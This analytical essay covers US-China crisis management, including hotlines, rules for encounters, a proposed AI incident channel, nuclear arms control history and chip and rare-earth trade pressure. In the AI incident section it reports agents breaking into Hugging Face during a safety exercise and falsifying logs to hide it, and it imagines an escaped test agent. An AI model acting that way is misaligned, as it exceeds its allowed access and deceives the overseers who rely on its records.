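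Chinese officials have compared the American idea of guardrails to a seat belt for a speeding driver. They say the United States should slow down if it wants to be safe, and that a seat belt only encourages it to drive faster. In *An Opportunity to Strengthen China-U.S. Crisis Management* (2025), the Chinese security scholar Zhang Tuosheng supports hotlines and rules for encounters, but says China can't accept an approach in which Washington first creates a crisis, as he says it did with Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and then demands help managing it. Douglas Paal, a former American official, told China Daily that China seems to see guardrails as a way to enable American behaviour it does not accept.

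Western scholars call a similar problem the stability-instability paradox. In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that if both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, they may feel freer to fight smaller ones. The usual example is the 1999 Kargil war, in which Pakistani soldiers crossed into Indian-held Kashmir a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons. Evidence for a general pattern is weak. Robert Rauchhaus found in 2009 that pairs of nuclear states fought fewer wars but had more minor clashes. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller reworked the statistics in 2015 and found no significant difference in either.

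Whether safety rules backfire depends on how much more pressure a side applies because of them. Suppose each American patrol near China adds one in 100,000 to the chance of war, and Washington runs 200 a year, for a total annual risk of 0.2 per cent. Suppose better rules then halve the risk of each patrol. The total would fall to 0.15 per cent if Washington ran 300 patrols, return to 0.2 per cent at 400, and rise to 0.25 per cent at 500. The seat-belt argument, that safety measures encourage offsetting risk-taking, therefore shows that the rules make war more likely only if they lead Washington to more than double its patrols.

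American freedom of navigation operations in the South China Sea, which challenge Chinese maritime claims, rose from one in 2015 to ten in 2020, according to press counts that International Crisis Group cites. The rise followed the 2014 rules of behaviour, which fits the objection that such rules encourage more patrols, but the number fell to five in 2021 under the same rules. The Trump administration had stepped up patrols because it thought the danger of accidents was small compared with the danger of being absent, so it would probably have sent the ships even without the rules.

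China's decision to cut contact in August 2022 is a better test of whether channels encourage American patrols. If they do, the cut should have made Washington more careful, but two American cruisers sailed through the Taiwan Strait on 28 August, just over three weeks later. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the whole previous decade, and reported fewer after the leaders met that November. These figures don't prove that talks make flying safer, because the two years began before the cut and Beijing probably ordered both the interceptions and the silence for the same political reasons. But they don't support the idea that ending talks makes the United States more careful.

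The evidence on real seat belts gives the objection little support either. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car safety rules had saved almost no lives because drivers took more risks. Later studies, including one by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav in 2003, found that belts reduce deaths overall and that drivers change their behaviour little.

Beijing can still be right that the rules would hurt its own interests. If they led Washington to run 300 patrols instead of 200, China would face 50% more patrols off its coast, even though the chance of war would fall. Washington is focused on the risk of war, while Beijing also cares about the number of American ships. Zhang responds by defining crisis management to include preventing crises as well as controlling them. American officials are unlikely to accept this if prevention means giving up visits and patrols that they consider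 lawful.

This difference may shrink as China's navy grows. By one measure, it expanded from 110 ships in 2000 to 360 in 2020, and it now operates in other countries' coastal zones. The Soviet navy accepted rules in 1972, when it was sending large numbers of ships to sea, and China's navy has more reason to want predictable encounters when it operates far from home.

### Withholding contact as leverage

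A Pacific Forum (2022) essay argued against offering China another hotline, saying it would give Americans false hope. The essay warned that Beijing stalls until it has the most leverage and views hotlines as tools to manipulate crises rather than solve them. China's record fits this argument. Beijing suspended contact during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, after the 2001 aircraft collision and in 2022. A Chinese military textbook from 2020 treats crises as chances to make opponents reveal their intentions.

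A government that badly wants contact may make concessions to restore it, which gives the rival a reason to cut contact again. When the defence policy talks resumed in January 2024, the Chinese side demanded fewer American operations in the South China Sea, according to The Washington Times (2024). Washington made no public commitment to reduce them, and the talks continued. Beijing seems to have gained very little on its main military demand from the seventeen-month suspension, though it may have made American officials more cautious in ways that aren't public.

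A hotline is inexpensive and worth having even though it may not help in a crisis. In the earlier break-even calculation, a war counts as a loss of 10,000 units. If a hotline cuts the chance of war in a single crisis by one in 10,000, it is worth one unit, far more than the price of the equipment. It stops being worthwhile if the United States gives up something valuable to keep it open, or if commanders take bigger risks because they expect somebody to answer.

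Rules for ships are harder to suspend than a hotline between ministers, because captains can follow them without asking the capital. Routine notices, such as those given before missile launches, are also harder to use as a political gesture, because neither side has to agree to talk. China gave the United States some notice before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024, although no general agreement required it. Zhang proposes making such notices mutual.

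### Human control of military AI

In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The promise was easy to make because neither government had announced any wish to let a machine decide. It also covers only the final decision, so a president could still order a launch because an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles. According to War on the Rocks, false intelligence produced by AI almost brought Washington and Beijing to war in spring 2026, while American forces were operating against Iran.

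Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives three versions of the agreement from the same interview: humans should always take part in any military decision that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous for major military actions, and no major military operation should begin without a human being involved.

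These are different rules. The first would forbid a ship's defensive guns from firing automatically at an incoming missile, which navies have allowed for decades because sailors react too slowly. The other two would let a drone swarm choose its own targets, provided that a human had ordered the operation or that nobody called the action major. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the understanding. China's official news agency quoted Xi only as saying that AI should remain under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The understanding is close to useless as a rule for officers until somebody writes it down, though it may make fielding a fully autonomous command system slightly more embarrassing for either government.

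### What an AI incident notice would need

The AI channel came out of talks in New York in September 2026, where Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts this proposal with Trump's public remarks. On the day of his summit with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is". The two governments still agreed to a regular AI dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026). Their militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

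The White House said the leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but Xinhua's list of the same results uses "AI". The two sides would have to agree on more than the term before either could send a notice.

Governments first need to define an incident. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, described two kinds to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster: accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks using AI. Notifying a rival makes sense mainly for the first kind, since governments don't usually announce their own attacks. A notice might cover an event like the one in July 2026, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it.

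The two sides also need a threshold for notifying each other. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. But a notice is most useful before the harm, while the victim is still working out who is responsible. If the threshold is very low, officials will receive so many notices that they stop reading them. Two levels might work better, with an immediate call for any AI system loose in the other country's networks and a periodic summary of lesser events. Sisson thinks anything involving nuclear command systems should reach the leaders quickly.

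Governments can't report incidents that companies don't tell them about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal law. California gives large developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to a state office, which is far too slow for an attack that spreads in minutes. China's cybersecurity rules require reports of serious incidents within hours, but they were written for network failures and break-ins, not for an AI model misbehaving in a laboratory. Companies also have reasons to hide embarrassing failures, as the Soviet satellite programme did in 1983.

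Finally, a hotline needs someone to answer it. In May 2026 the two countries' trade negotiators were mainly coordinating the AI talks, according to a Fudan University page that cites Reuters. Those officials speak often, which is an advantage over a military line that nobody answers. But they also argue about tariffs and chips, and if those talks go badly, either side could suspend the AI channel along with everything else. Trade officials would also need technical staff, available at any hour, who could tell an accident from an attack.

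Suppose an American company's test agent escapes and breaks into a Chinese port's computers. The port's engineers see an intrusion from American servers. Observers could check Johnson's message about the aircraft by watching them, but a call saying the intrusion was an accident would prove little by itself, because a spy agency could say the same to cover a real operation. The caller would have to give details the Chinese side could check, such as the addresses the agent is using and when the company will shut it down. If the intrusion stops at the stated time, the explanation becomes more believable. Sharing those details may reveal how the agent works or which weaknesses it used, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well the two sides protect such information.

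In 1963 Washington and Moscow had their hotline working ten weeks after they agreed to build it. Ten weeks after the September 2026 summit, neither Washington nor Beijing had announced that the AI channel was open, published a definition of an incident or said who would answer. The 1963 hotline was easier to set up, because a teleprinter link was simpler to build and both sides already knew what counted as a nuclear attack.

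## Arms control between rivals that keep competing

Hotlines and rules for ships leave each side free to build whatever weapons it likes. Arms control means agreed limits on weapons or their use between parties that may remain enemies. It demands more, because a government that signs a treaty may give up the weapons its rival finds hardest to match. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued that rivals still had good reason to sign, because enemies share an interest in making war less likely, less destructive if it comes, and less costly to prepare for. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a critical essay on Schelling, quotes their premise that both superpowers were to some extent "trapped by our military technology".

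### When fear makes striking first attractive

Crisis stability is a situation in which neither side has a reason to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Suppose two nuclear powers must each decide whether to wait or strike, with losses in the units of the earlier break-even calculation, where a nuclear war costs 10,000. Both have accurate missiles and some missile defence, so whichever strikes first destroys much of the other's arsenal and suffers less in return. One side's losses, with invented numbers, look like this:

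| | The other side waits | The other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **This side waits** | 0 | 10,000 |
| **This side strikes** | 2,000 | 6,000 |

Unlike Fearon's gunslingers, who would each have liked to shoot the other in the back, neither side here wants to attack, because both do best if both wait. But a government that expects an attack would rather strike and lose 6,000 than wait and lose 10,000. If *q* is the chance that the other side is about to strike, a government loses 10,000*q* on average by waiting and 2,000 + 4,000*q* by striking, so striking is better once *q* passes one in three.

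Each side's fear of attack can then increase the other's. American leaders who put *q*, the chance of a Soviet strike, at 20 per cent would wait. But they know that Soviet leaders are making the same estimate about them and may put the chance of an American strike at 40 per cent. That makes a Soviet strike much more likely than 20 per cent. The Americans then have a reason to strike, and the Soviets can foresee this. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

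Limits on certain weapons can reduce the incentive to strike first. Suppose a treaty bans missile defences and cuts the missiles best suited to destroying other missiles, so that a first striker still loses 9,000 and each side loses 9,500 in a simultaneous exchange. Striking is now better only if *q* is above about 95 per cent, so leaders who are just as suspicious as before may do better to wait. But if war came anyway, it would be worse for whoever started it. Schelling and Halperin's aims of making war less likely and making it less destructive can therefore conflict.

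The advantage of striking first depends heavily on how many warheads each missile carries. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires everything destroys 500 missiles and has none left. With ten per missile, it destroys all 1,000 by firing 200 and keeps 800.

Gavin, a historian, doubts that wars start this way. He thinks the strategists misread 1914 and Pearl Harbor, which grew out of political decisions more than military timetables. The rarity of pre-emptive wars supports him, though a nuclear war would be so destructive that even a rare cause deserves attention. He notes that in July 1961 Schelling sent President Kennedy a memorandum on Berlin, recommending that if nuclear weapons had to be used, a few should be used to frighten Moscow, not to win battles. A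 government can't easily reduce the risk of war while using that risk as a threat, so any side that relies on its rival's fear has a reason to dislike a treaty that makes war less likely.

### Four decades of treaties

| Agreement | Limits | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Two missile defence sites each, later one, with 100 interceptors per site | Satellites and other remote sensors |
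| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | A five-year freeze on long-range missile launchers, at 2,358 Soviet and 1,710 American | Satellites and other remote sensors |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections, including a permanent post outside one factory in each country |
| START, 1991 | 6,000 strategic warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers each | Inspections, data exchanges, shared recordings of test flights |
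| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each | Up to 18 inspections a year, data exchanges |

The ABM Treaty came closest to the theory. It kept both superpowers from building national missile defences for 30 years, so each could be sure it could retaliate.

SALT I did much worse because of how the two sides checked it. Moscow refused inspectors, so negotiators could limit only what satellites could count, which was silos and submarines. Each side could still put as many warheads as it liked on each missile. Both added warheads, and the Soviet strategic total roughly quadrupled between 1972 and the late 1980s. By the silo arithmetic, that made a first strike more attractive than it had been before the freeze. *The Nixon Administration, the MIRV-Mistake, and the SALT Negotiations*, a Wilson Center paper, concludes that the agreement spurred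 the arms race.

By 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev had accepted inspectors on Soviet soil, which made tighter limits possible. Under the INF Treaty the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, including the Pershing IIs whose short flight time had worried Moscow in 1983. A total ban like this one is easier to check than a ceiling, because finding a single banned missile proves a violation.

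START limited warheads, which SALT I had not done, as well as launchers. It also required Moscow to halve its force of 308 heavy missiles, each of which carried ten warheads. Under New START, an American inspector could visit a Russian missile base, pick a missile and count the warheads on it.

### Limits as a way to compete

Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that governments have often used treaties to hold back their rivals, contrary to the hawks' complaint that treaties hold back whichever side is ahead. People who blame wars on arms industries want treaties to bring disarmament, those who blame particular weapons want stability, and those who blame particular states want an advantage for the peaceful ones. Maurer finds many of this last group among the Americans who negotiated with Moscow.

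The ABM Treaty is an example of arms control between rivals that kept competing. In March 1969 Melvin Laird, Richard Nixon's defence secretary, proposed missile defences at 12 American sites. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce a system far better than any Soviet one. Then the Senate split 50–50 on funding the first phase, and the vice-president broke the tie. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would fund only two sites, so they backed a treaty that would limit the Soviets to the same number. When senators later seemed willing to fund more, the Pentagon asked for four American sites to one Soviet site. Moscow insisted on equality, and Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger gave way.

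The Pentagon still got several things it wanted. The treaty let both sides keep testing missile defences and research new kinds, and it let either side withdraw. George W. Bush announced in 2001 that the United States would withdraw. In the view of people like Laird, the treaty had held back Soviet defences until American ones were ready.

In a later book on the SALT talks, Maurer argues that Nixon, Kissinger and Laird meant to steer nuclear competition towards areas of American advantage. That fits the race in accuracy and submarine tracking that worried Soviet leaders in the 1980s. If he is right, the treaties were part of the pressure. Maurer has since drawn advice from this history. According to NPEC's *Making Arms Control Competitive Again*, his first rule is that Washington should avoid limiting technologies in which it has a decisive lead.

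Maurer suggests that a rival may sign such a treaty because its negotiators misjudge the terms, or because a weak leader needs the success at home. The two sides may also want different things. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted six tons of battleships for every ten tons the United States was allowed, and in return the United States agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific. That gave Japan the advantage near home. Both governments could believe they had got what they wanted, and for some years both probably had.

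The history of SALT I gives reason to be wary of this approach. A race in accuracy makes striking first attractive, so a treaty that gives one side an advantage can also reduce crisis stability. The advantage may not last either. The Soviets put their extra warheads on larger missiles than the Americans had, and by the late 1970s American hawks were warning that these could destroy the American silos. After the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia revived the Soviet gliding warhead.

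### Lulled democracies and broken promises

An older objection from hawks is that treaties favour dictatorships. They argue that once an agreement is signed, voters and legislators in a democracy relax and cut defence spending, while the dictatorship builds up to the limit or past it.

The naval treaties between the world wars are the best evidence that arms control can restrain one rival more than another. The United States built fewer warships than the treaties allowed until the mid-1930s, while Japan built close to its limits, and Japan and Germany both cheated. But the Depression and isolationism would have held down American shipbuilding even without a treaty.

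The United States was not lulled after 1972. Gavin lists the weapons it went on to buy: the MX missile, the Trident D-5 submarine missile, the Pershing II, cruise missiles and the B-1 bomber. Laird had made his support for SALT I conditional on new weapons, so the treaty may even have increased the spending. Missile defence is better evidence of lulling, because the United States shut its only site in 1976 after a few months of operation, while the Soviets kept theirs around Moscow. But the tied vote in the Senate came almost three years before the treaty, so Congress had already lost interest. A Harvard study of past agreements, edited by Albert Carnesale and Richard Haass in 1987, concluded that arms control had been less useful than its supporters hoped and less dangerous than its critics feared.

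The Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty by building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, which American satellites spotted under construction in 1983. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards, because one deep inland might help to guide interceptors. Moscow said for years that the radar was for tracking spacecraft. In October 1989 its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it broke the treaty, and the Soviets tore it down. They had probably chosen the site because one inland radar was cheaper than two on the frozen northern coast.

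Russia breached the INF Treaty with its 9M729 cruise missile. It tested the missile to well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships. According to American intelligence, it then tested the same missile at shorter range from a mobile launcher, so that each set of tests looked legal and the banned weapon stayed hidden. INF inspections had ended in 2001. Washington raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and accused it publicly in 2014, but Russia denied the charge and deployed the missile. The United States left the treaty in 2019, citing the violation and China's many missiles of the same range, which China was free to build because it had never signed.

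American intelligence caught the violation in both cases, so the critics' fear of undetected cheating looks exaggerated. Their complaint about enforcement is much stronger. The Soviets gave up the radar after the United States refused to conclude START until they did. Washington had no comparable missile to deploy in response to the 9M729 and no treaty that Russia badly wanted, and six years of protests achieved nothing.

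Cheating also matters more when a treaty leaves fewer weapons. Hiding 150 warheads adds about a tenth to a force of 1,550 but half to a force of 300. Deeper cuts therefore need more intrusive inspection, and smaller nuclear powers have the most to fear from cheating.

### The end of New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over Western support for Ukraine, but said it would respect the numerical limits. Vladimir Putin later offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump turned this down and made no attempt to negotiate a successor, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast from the week the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein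 (2026) mention reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. The six months ended in August, and by December there were still no negotiations.

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes the end of limits on American and Russian nuclear warheads to the war in Ukraine and American worries about China. Washington had agreed to the limits with one large nuclear rival in mind, and many officials thought they were too low once they expected two. Either country can now add stored warheads to its existing missiles, which is much quicker than building new missiles.

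On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration gave no timetable and did not mention talks on cuts, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

### Why China refuses limits

China has about 600 warheads. According to Peach (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction*, it is expected to have 1,000 by 2030. Since 2021, researchers have found more than 300 new missile silos in China's western deserts.

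Beijing usually argues that a freeze would lock in China's inferiority, since the American stockpile is about 3,700 warheads and the Russian one about 4,400. On the morning of the Shenzhen summit, Trump told Fox News that the Chinese would stop building if he cut 2,000 weapons. That would leave the United States with 1,700, still nearly three times China's present force. Xi's statement at the summit left out the usual demand that the two larger powers cut first, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). He offered nothing in its place.

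Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, according to the Polish defence site Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so enough of its small force has to survive an attack to retaliate. Telling the Americans how many missiles it has and where they are would give them a target list. This argument weakens as the arsenal grows and commercial satellites photograph the silos, but nobody outside China can be sure which silos hold missiles.

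American missile defence makes Beijing even less willing to accept arms control. If an American first strike destroyed nine-tenths of a rival's warheads and defences then stopped 50 more (both figures are invented for illustration), Russia would still land 390 of its 4,400 warheads, but China would land only 10 of its 600. Golden Dome, the missile shield that Trump announced in 2025, therefore threatens China's deterrent far more than Russia's. Peach describes a July 2025 meeting of American and Chinese experts at which the Chinese participants also worried that the shield's interceptors in space could attack satellites.

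According to van der Horst and Niu's *Navigating Multipolarity*, American specialists answer that the rapid growth of China's nuclear arsenal is itself destabilising, and that a treaty without China is incomplete. These specialists also doubt China's no-first-use promise. China would be building silos whether it feared attack or wanted more than security, so the build-up alone doesn't reveal its motive. Beijing could help clarify this by explaining how large a force it thinks is enough, which it has never done.

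### Two meanings of strategic stability

In nuclear matters, strategic stability usually means crisis stability together with arms race stability, where neither side has a reason to start an arms race. Trump and Xi used a similar phrase in Beijing in May 2026, when they agreed to build "constructive strategic stability". Rust (2026), in *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations*, explains that they meant a broader relationship with cooperation, limited competition and manageable differences. An American official could agree to that without accepting anything about nuclear weapons.

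China wants the United States to accept mutual vulnerability, meaning that neither side can fully prevent the other from retaliating. Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence, is meant to protect the United States from such retaliation. Gavin thinks the Cold War shows that accepting vulnerability also causes difficulty with allies. West Germany went without nuclear weapons because it trusted the United States to use its own in Germany's defence, but that promise was hard to believe from a country that had accepted that its own cities would be destroyed in return. Japan and South Korea could doubt American protection against China for the same reason.

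The American and Chinese governments last met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023. China then broke off the talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

### When pressing rivals have agreed

Susan Thornton, a retired American diplomat, argues in a Stimson Center commentary that the American–Soviet agreements depended on conditions that China and the United States lack. Relations between Washington and Moscow were improving, their arsenals were roughly equal, both sides wanted to save money, and each could open up to the other without losing more than it gained.

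The superpowers did not have to stop competing to agree on arms control. In May 1972 Nixon mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, and two weeks later he was in Moscow to sign the ABM Treaty and SALT I. Washington was still arming the Afghan guerrillas when it signed the INF Treaty. Neither side tied the weapons talks to winning those wars, which probably mattered more than whether they were competing. Russia now links arms control to Ukraine, and China links it to Taiwan.

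Rough equality mattered mainly because it gave each side something to trade. Moscow showed little interest in limiting missile defences when Lyndon Johnson proposed it, but accepted American terms after Congress voted money for the first sites. Negotiations over missiles in Europe followed the same pattern in 1987. Pressure can therefore help produce an agreement, as long as the side applying it is willing to give up the weapon. Reagan got the INF Treaty while keeping his missile shield, but only because Gorbachev gave way on the shield.

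Both sides also needed a way to verify compliance that suited what they were limiting. Satellites were enough for silos, but limits on warheads had to wait for inspectors. Verification will be harder for proposed limits on AI development, since satellites can't count computer programs. The need for verification also rules out most numerical deals with China for now, but perhaps not all of them. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the United States, Russia and China could all promise to keep to New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China could easily make that promise, since it would probably stay under the limit even if it filled every launcher it has. But the promise would do little to slow China's build-up, and without inspections it could collapse after the first accusation of cheating.

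A larger bargain might resemble the one of 1972, limiting Golden Dome in return for limits on Chinese missiles. The timing would be good, because American participants in the 2025 talks doubted that Golden Dome would be working before Trump leaves office, and governments find it easier to give up a weapon they don't yet have. But Washington also wants missile defence against North Korea, and fear of small arsenals like North Korea's was among its reasons for leaving the ABM Treaty.

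## Trade and chip pressure between the United States and China

No treaty limits American and Chinese weapons, but since 2025 the two governments have bargained almost continuously over tariffs, minerals and computer chips. Evan Medeiros, who worked on Asia in Barack Obama's White House, calls these trade talks "the arms control of the 21st century" in *A New and Dangerous Era for US-China Ties*. The bargaining began after each government tried to hurt the other's economy and found that the other could hurt it back, which makes it the best current test of retaliation in kind.

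### How a chokepoint works

A buyer's losses in a tariff war depend on how quickly it can find another supplier, as well as on the value of the trade. In April 2025 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, was comparing only the value when he said China was "playing with a pair of twos." The United States bought about three times as much from China as it sold there, so he thought China had more to lose.

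A chokepoint is a stage in a supply chain that one country controls and others can't quickly replace. The United States has one in advanced chips. American firms design most of the best AI chips, and nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools or software. Washington can therefore forbid a factory in Taiwan from making certain chips for a Chinese customer, and cut off its access to American tools if it disobeys.

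China can use its minerals to put pressure on the United States. According to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, which is used in chips and radars. It also makes about nine-tenths of the strongest permanent magnets, which contain rare-earth metals and are used in electric motors in cars and missiles. The United States imported only about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, compared with roughly $440 billion of goods from China.

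In an invented example, cutting off a mineral costs the seller 1 unit a month and the buyer 20, and the buyer needs 24 months to build its own supply. The buyer would lose 480 units, or only 120 if it had started building 18 months before the cut-off. The seller's leverage therefore shrinks as the buyer prepares. Because a buyer usually starts preparing in earnest after the first cut-off, a government that uses a chokepoint loses some of its leverage.

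### Chip controls and the first replies

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration banned unlicensed sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machinery to make advanced chips. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said the month before that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Officials described the policy as a small yard with a high fence, and hoped Beijing would see it as separate from ordinary trade.

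Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded to the rule by making chips for China that fell just below its limits. Washington closed that gap in October 2023. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, Washington also restricted more types of chipmaking equipment and extended the equipment licence requirements to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes.

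China was slow at first to retaliate against American chip restrictions. In 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from the American memory-chip maker Micron, and began to require licences to export gallium and germanium. On 2 December 2024 the United States added limits on exports of high-bandwidth memory and put 140 more companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. The next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Nvidia lost sales, American buyers paid more for the metals, and Chinese AI companies paid high prices for whatever chips they could find.

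### The 2025 escalation

Donald Trump raised the new tariffs on Chinese goods in steps from 10 per cent in February 2025 to 145 per cent in April. He expected Beijing to ask for a deal, but it raised its own tariffs on American goods to 125 per cent. On 4 April it also began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements, including two that keep magnets working at high temperatures.

The licences did more damage than the Chinese tariffs. Ford stopped work at its Chicago plant for a week in May because it lacked magnets, and European parts makers, whose governments had not imposed similar tariffs on China, also shut production lines. On 12 May, in Geneva, the United States and China cut their new tariffs to 30 and 10 per cent respectively for 90 days.

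That agreement nearly collapsed within weeks. American officials understood that magnet exports would resume at once, but Chinese officials went on approving licences one by one. In late May the United States stopped sales of chip-design software and some jet-engine parts to China. Negotiators met in London in June, and each side agreed to release the exports it was holding back.

The next round began on 29 September, when the Commerce Department extended its trade blacklist to any company at least half owned by a listed one. The rule, which American officials treated as closing a loophole, stopped Chinese firms from buying through subsidiaries but also caught thousands of companies overnight. On 9 October China announced controls on more rare earths, batteries and related equipment. According to Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025), Beijing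 also claimed authority over some goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value, so a foreign part worth $100,000 could need a Chinese licence because of $100 of material.

The Chinese controls copied the American method. They claimed authority over foreign-made goods, much like the rule Washington uses against chip factories abroad, and they also covered companies half owned by a listed company. Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff, and American shares had their worst day since April.

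When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, Trump reduced the overall tariff on Chinese goods from 57 to 47 per cent, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Chine : Washington met en garde ses entreprises contre des risques « accrus »* (2026). China agreed to keep supplying rare earths and to resume buying American soybeans. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025) reports that Washington suspended its subsidiaries rule as China suspended the October controls. China also paused the 2024 ban on gallium and the other metals.

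At Busan, the United States mostly regained what it had at the start of 2025. China promised to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year, slightly less than it had bought in 2024. The United States also regained access to magnets, which China had exported freely until April. Washington kept tariffs much higher than in 2024, but American importers paid most of them, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down those that rested on emergency powers.

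The tariffs hurt China too. Its exports to the United States fell by about a fifth in 2025, but it sold more elsewhere and its total exports grew. The tariffs failed Mahnken's test for cost imposition. China's rare-earth controls came closer to passing because they changed American policy within weeks.

### Three summits and a deadline

In 2026 the two leaders tried to turn the truce into something more lasting. Trump visited Beijing in May, where they adopted the phrase "constructive strategic stability", and Xi came to Washington in September. They agreed to discuss lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods and to open the AI incident channel. They also extended the truce from 10 November to 10 January 2027. Bessent said China was buying the soybeans but falling short on other farm goods, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026).

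Both governments kept up the pressure between summits. In June China put export controls on ten American companies after Washington expanded a blacklist. In July the United States restricted foreign-made robots. But each government kept its replies narrow enough to preserve the truce, which neither had managed in 2025.

Sun (2026), in *China–US Relations After Trump's Beijing Visit*, explains this restraint by comparing it to nuclear deterrence. Each side has an economic second strike: it can still do serious harm after the other has struck first, so both are cautious without trusting each other. The comparison is useful but fails over time, because a country can escape a chokepoint by building mines and factories, whereas the United States could not end its vulnerability to Soviet missiles in the 1980s.

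Both countries are trying to reduce their dependence on each other. Medeiros writes that the Trump administration expects to close its minerals gap in one or two years, while most experts think it will take at least five. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong said in The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) that Beijing's priority is to end its dependence on the United States within two to three years. The side that succeeds first could press the other with less fear of retaliation. The other side would therefore have a reason to use its leverage before losing it, much as Japan in 1941 had a reason to act before its oil ran out. Losing the ability to cut off magnets is far less frightening than running out of oil, so this is more likely to cause another trade war than a military one.

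### Chips in other countries' data centres

By 2026 the chip controls had a large gap, because Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand for American chips fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where new data centres served Chinese customers. The Business Times cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented foreign capacity would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 and smuggled chips another 7 per cent.

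On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department released a rule to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips abroad. Suppliers now need a licence to send these chips to a data centre that will give a Chinese-owned company more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Most shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need one, unless they go to American companies.

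Washington presented this as closing a loophole and seems to have expected Beijing to protest but go ahead with the summit. Beijing called it a breach of the leaders' understanding. According to The Business Times, the two governments had a tacit bargain in which the United States held off new technology restrictions and China kept exporting the minerals. Nobody had written down whether tightening an existing restriction counted as imposing a new one.

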